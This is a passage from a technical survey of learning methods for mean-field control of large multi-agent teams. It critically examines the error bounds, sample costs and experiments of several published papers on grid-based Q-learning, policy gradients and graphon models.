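The algorithm of Gu and colleagues uses the grid of distributions and rules described earlier, with width ε. For each grid point, it estimates and stores a reward and a next distribution from observations within ε of the point. It then applies the Bellman equation repeatedly on the grid until the values converge. The next distribution usually falls between grid points, so the algorithm interpolates with a kernel, a weighted average over the grid points within ε. One observation near each grid point is enough because the infinite population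 moves deterministically.

The published bound on the difference between the learned values and the N-agent problem's true values is

[ (L + 2γN_K L_K V_max L_Φ)/(1 − γ) + 2L/((1 − γL_Φ)(1 − γ)) ] · ε + C̃/√N.

Here L = R + 2L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the aggregated reward, L_Φ = 2L_P + 1 is that of Φ, and V_max = R/(1 − γ). N_K is the number of grid points in each weighted average, and L_K measures how fast the weights change.

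The bound does not vanish as ε goes to zero, despite its factor of ε, because L_K also depends on ε. At any point at least one weight is 1/N_K or more, and it has to fall to zero within a distance of 2ε, so L_K is at least 1/(2N_K ε). The term with L_K therefore never drops below γV_max L_Φ/(1 − γ), however fine the grid. With the constants of the earlier numerical example, this lower limit is 9.3, which exceeds the largest possible error of 6.67.

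The algorithm's error bound is loose. The proof uses the steepness of the kernel to bound the effect of a small error in the next distribution. If it used the Lipschitz constant of the true value function instead, the bound would not depend on L_K, and the grid error in the same example would be at most 188ε.

If every estimated value is within η of its true value, a controller that always picks the rule with the highest estimate loses at most 2η/(1 − γ) in reward in the infinite model, which is 1,250ε here. Using this bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 would take a grid of about 2×10¹² points, even with two states and two actions. The controller may also switch rules abruptly, so the 1/√N theorem for Lipschitz policies may not apply, but Motte and Pham's theorem does.

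The algorithm also has to reach every part of the grid. Gu and colleagues assume that some sequence of at most M rules can steer the population from any distribution to the neighbourhood of any other. If the controller explores by choosing among the N_H rules on the grid at random, the expected time to visit every grid point is at most

(M + 1) · N_H^(M+1) · ln(number of grid points).

With ε = 0.1 and M = 3, this is about 3×10⁹ steps for two states and two actions, and 6×10¹⁷ for the computer network with four states. The paper later gives the number of samples as order log(1/ε), which can't be right because the algorithm must visit every grid point at least once. With a simulator that can start from any distribution, the algorithm avoids the search and needs one sample per grid point.

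### Natural policy gradient

Mondal and colleagues use a neural network instead of a grid. It takes an agent's state and the population distribution as input and returns action probabilities. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ in steps. At each step the algorithm estimates the advantage A(x, μ, u), which is how much better action u is than the policy's average action in that situation. It then looks for the direction w that minimises

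E[ (A(x, μ, u) − (1 − γ) w·∇ log π_θ(u | x, μ))² ]

and moves θ a little way along it. Actions with a positive advantage tend to become more likely.

Let π₁, …, π_J be the policies after each step, and let V_θ be the highest value in the infinite model that the network can achieve with any parameters. The convergence result, which Mondal and colleagues take from earlier work on single-agent learning, is

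V_θ − (1/J) Σⱼ J(πⱼ) ≤ √b/(1 − γ) + ε,

after a number of samples of order ε⁻³. Halving ε therefore takes eight times as many samples. The constant b is a bound on the squared error that remains after the best choice of w, measured on the situations that the optimal policy visits. Further training does not reduce it, though a richer network may. A small b can still matter over a long horizon. With b = 0.0001 the bias term is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99.

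V_θ is the best value within the network's class, so the gap V − V_θ adds to this bound. The result also assumes that every change in the parameters changes the policy by some minimum amount. Most networks violate this because they turn scores into probabilities with softmax, and adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Combining this result with their approximation theorem, Mondal and colleagues bound the difference between the best N-agent value and the average of the J(πⱼ) by

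√b/(1 − γ) + C · max{ε, (√|X| + √|U|)/√N}.

This compares the team's optimum with what the infinite model predicts for the learned policies, so a bound on the team's loss must also include their evaluation gap, which is again of order 1/√N. The approximation theorem has the flaw described earlier when the network of influence affects transitions, but the argument holds under uniform influence.

The number of samples needed for a given ε does not depend on N. But to benefit from the smaller finite-population error of a larger team, the designer must reduce ε in proportion to 1/√N, and the number of samples then grows as N^1.5. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 would take a thousand times as many samples.

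### The cost of learning on distributions

The number of states matters so much because the grid grows rapidly with it. The table gives the number of grid points for two actions when all shares and probabilities are multiples of 0.1.

| States | Distributions | Rules | Pairs of distribution and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 121 | 1,331 |
| 4 | 286 | 14,641 | 4.2 million |
| 10 | 92,378 | 2.6×10¹⁰ | 2.4×10¹⁵ |
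| 20 | 2.0×10⁷ | 6.7×10²⁰ | 1.3×10²⁸ |

Most of the growth comes from the rules, because each rule needs a separate probability for every state. In their 2026 monograph, Carmona and Laurière use discretised distributions for their general model but policy gradients for the linear-quadratic one, where the optimal rule is linear and has few parameters.

*Learning with Linear Function Approximations in Mean-Field Control* (Bayraktar and Kara, 2025) makes the model easier to learn. For each state and action, it expresses the cost and the transition probabilities as weighted sums of d known functions of the distribution and learns the weights by least squares. If these functions are the population's shares in each state, a problem with 20 states and two actions has 16,800 weights. The designer still has to solve the learned model's control problem, whose states are still distributions.

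Suppose some linear model is within ε of the truth at every distribution. The paper proves that the learned model is then within

ε · (1 + 2√d/√λ_min)

everywhere, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φ(μ)φ(μ)ᵀ over the training data, and φ(μ) lists the d functions. λ_min is small when the data contain little variety. This creates a difficulty for large teams, because the averaging that makes MFC accurate also keeps the population from visiting unusual distributions.

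For example, suppose there are two states, the functions are 1 and m, where m is the fraction of agents in one state, and agents explore by independent fair coin tosses. With 100 agents, m has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the factor multiplying ε is about 64. With 10,000 agents, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the factor is about 630. If a shared signal instead moves the population back and forth between m = 0.2 and m = 0.8, the factor is about 12 for a team of any size. Bayraktar and Kara recommend such shared randomness during exploration. It is necessary in the infinite population, where independent exploration produces a single predetermined path.

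When agents learn separately, they may also settle on different optimal policies. In one of the paper's examples, the cost is zero if the population splits evenly between two states and also if everyone is in state 0. If half the agents choose their state by coin toss and the other half go to state 0, three quarters of the population end up in state 0, at a cost of 1/4 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted cost is 2.25, although every agent follows an optimal policy. To avoid this cost, the agents have to agree on one of the policies beforehand.

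### Learning from a sample of agents

A learner can also train on a smaller finite problem with k agents, then use k randomly chosen agents to represent the population when the full team acts. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu take this approach in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for a system with one global agent and many local ones. They prove that the loss relative to the optimal policy is of order 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors, and that training takes time polynomial in k. Neither bound depends on the size of the full team.

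The degree of the polynomial depends on the number of states and actions. Twenty-five computers with four states and two actions can be arranged over the state-action pairs in 3.4 million ways, and a hundred in 2.6×10¹⁰. Sampling 100 agents instead of 25 halves the error bound but makes the table of values almost 8,000 times as large. Like the grid, the method suits large teams whose agents have few states.

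### The shared link

In 2020 Gu and colleagues tested kernel Q-learning on N senders that share a communication link of capacity 0.4N. A sender's state is its number of unsent packets, and its action is a sending rate. If the average rate F exceeds 0.4, each sender loses its packets with probability (F − 0.4)/F and has to send them again. The reward is 30 times throughput, minus 10 times squared latency, minus 50 times losses, and the discount factor is 0.5.

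The researchers trained the kernel Q-learning policy in the infinite model with ε = 0.1 and ran it on simulated teams of 5 to 100 senders, from 500 random starting profiles. They compared it with an earlier mean-field Q-learning method, a deep reinforcement learning method called Deep PPQ, and the decentralised protocol PCC-VIVACE. Deep PPQ did best below 35 senders but got worse as the team grew. Kernel Q-learning outperformed all three above 40 senders according to the experimental section, and above 50 according to the abstract.

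These are differences between the N-agent values of learned policies. They show that MFC learning scaled better than the methods available at the time, but they don't measure how close it came to the team's optimum.

The experiment gives some information about learning error, because Gu and colleagues repeated the training with the same grid but took each value from the single nearest grid point instead of a weighted average. With up to ten senders, the two versions performed about equally well, since a grid of width 0.1 fits the distributions that ten agents can form. With 65 or more senders, the kernel version scored 1.4 and the nearest-point version 1.07. The difference persisted in larger teams because it comes from the learned values, not from the finite population.

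The 1/√N theorem does not cover this experiment. Just above capacity, the probability of loss rises by 2.5 per unit of F, which makes L_P at least 1.25. Even for policies that ignore the population, γS is then at least 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75, above the theorem's limit of 1. Large teams still performed well, which is evidence that MFC can work outside the theorem's conditions, at least over a horizon of about two steps.

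### Epidemics and malware on graphons

In the first of two kinds of test, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a policy with ten blocks in the infinite model and ran it 1,000 times on teams of 10 to 100 agents. The evaluation gap shrank as the team grew, with the average reward approaching the infinite model's prediction for three different graphons.

Hu and colleagues then compared the graphon policy with three multi-agent learning methods on teams of 40. In the epidemic problem, being infected lowers an agent's reward by 2 per step, and keeping its distance lowers it by 0.3. An infected agent recovers with probability 0.3 per step, half the agents start infected, and an episode lasts 50 steps. In the malware problem, repairing itself lowers an agent's reward. The graphon policy had the highest reward in 8 of 9 epidemic settings and 6 of 9 malware settings. (One of the other methods has an epidemic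 score printed as +16.94, but rewards in this problem are never positive, so its minus sign must be missing.) Hu and colleagues trained their own method for 1,000 iterations and the others for 200, which may explain part of the difference.

Using more blocks allows a wider range of policies but makes learning harder. With a geometric graphon, where the weight between two agents falls with distance, the epidemic reward rose from −12.45 with two blocks to −9.82 with five, then fell to −10.52 with ten. A ten-block policy can represent any five-block policy, so the drop must come mainly from the difficulty of learning. Hu and colleagues also say that training becomes hard when the action space is too large.

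The epidemic problem is simple enough to give a lower bound on the policy gap. Keeping a distance gives complete protection in this experiment. If all 40 agents keep their distance until nobody is infected and then stop, the last infection disappears after about 10.6 steps on average. Distancing then lowers each agent's reward by 3.2 and infections lower it by another 3.3, for a total reward of about −6.5 on any of the three graphs. On the graph where all pairs have a weight of 0.8, the learned policy's total reward was between −15.4 and −15.7. Its policy gap relative to policies that can react to the number of infected agents is therefore at least 8.9.

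Much of this gap arises because the infection can die out in a finite team, which the infinite model leaves out. In an infinite population, the infected share shrinks but never reaches zero, so the infection returns once people stop distancing. In a team of a million, the infection would take about 39 steps to disappear, and waiting for that would bring the total to −15.

The policy class also matters. In the infinite model with the same weight of 0.8, a timetable in which everyone distances for 25 steps and then stops earns about −11.5, because the infection has little time to return before the episode ends. This timetable is not a fixed local policy, so it lies outside the benchmark class of Hu and colleagues, and the learned policy may still be near the best in that class.

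The malware problem is a weaker test of the approximation because the population affects only rewards. Hu and colleagues fixed the problem's random variable at 0.7 to stabilise training, so an agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, and errors in the distribution cannot build up from one step to the next.

### Firms that invest in quality

Mondal and colleagues tested their policy gradient on firms whose product quality has ten levels. Each firm has five neighbours and chooses at every step whether to invest. Its reward is its own quality, minus half the average quality of its neighbours, minus 0.5 if it invests. The network has one hidden layer, and training consists of 100 policy updates with 100 samples each. The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 random seeds and measured

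|J_N(π̂) − J(π̂)| / |J(π̂)|,

which fell as the number of firms grew. This is the relative evaluation gap of one policy, so it does not bound the team's loss.

The theory requires rewards to be affine in the neighbours' average, but Mondal and colleagues also tested rewards that raise this average to the power 1.1 or 1.2. The error again fell with N, but these powers are so close to 1 that the test could hardly have failed. If quality levels are independent and spread evenly from 1 to 10, the variation among groups of five neighbours changes the average reward by only about 0.025 per step at a power of 1.2, compared with about 0.8 at a power of 2. Neither change shrinks as firms are added, so a test with squared averages would show much more clearly whether five neighbours are enough.

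### How to measure the policy gap

Measuring the policy gap requires V_N, or at least an upper bound on it. Showing that a policy beats other learned policies provides neither, and the 2025 and 2026 comparisons on sparse graphs have the same limitation.

Exact calculation is often feasible for small teams of interchangeable agents, because the controller needs only the number of agents in each state and taking each action. The table gives the number of possible combinations of these counts for the problems above.

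| Problem | Agents | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Shared link, with 0 or 1 unsent packets and rates of 0 or 1 | 100 | 5,151 |
| Epidemic, equal weights between all pairs | 40 | 12,341 |
| Firms, each a neighbour of the other five | 6 | 177,100 |
| Malware, equal weights between all pairs | 40 | 1.2 million |

Ordinary dynamic programming can handle tables of this size and would give the best central value. Simulating the learned policy on the same team would give J_N(π̂), and the difference between the two values is the total loss. Solving the infinite model accurately as well would separate the loss due to learning from the loss due to the finite population. Repeating the calculation for several team sizes would show whether the loss shrinks like 1/√N, faster, or not at all.

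Some special models can also be solved exactly for large teams. In linear-quadratic problems, Riccati equations give the optimum for any N, and Carmona and Laurière set out the finite-agent version of such a model next to its mean-field limit. Where no exact solution is available, an upper bound on V_N can replace it. In restless bandits, for example, no real policy can exceed the value of the relaxed problem. A learned policy within 2% of that value is also within 2% of the team's optimum.
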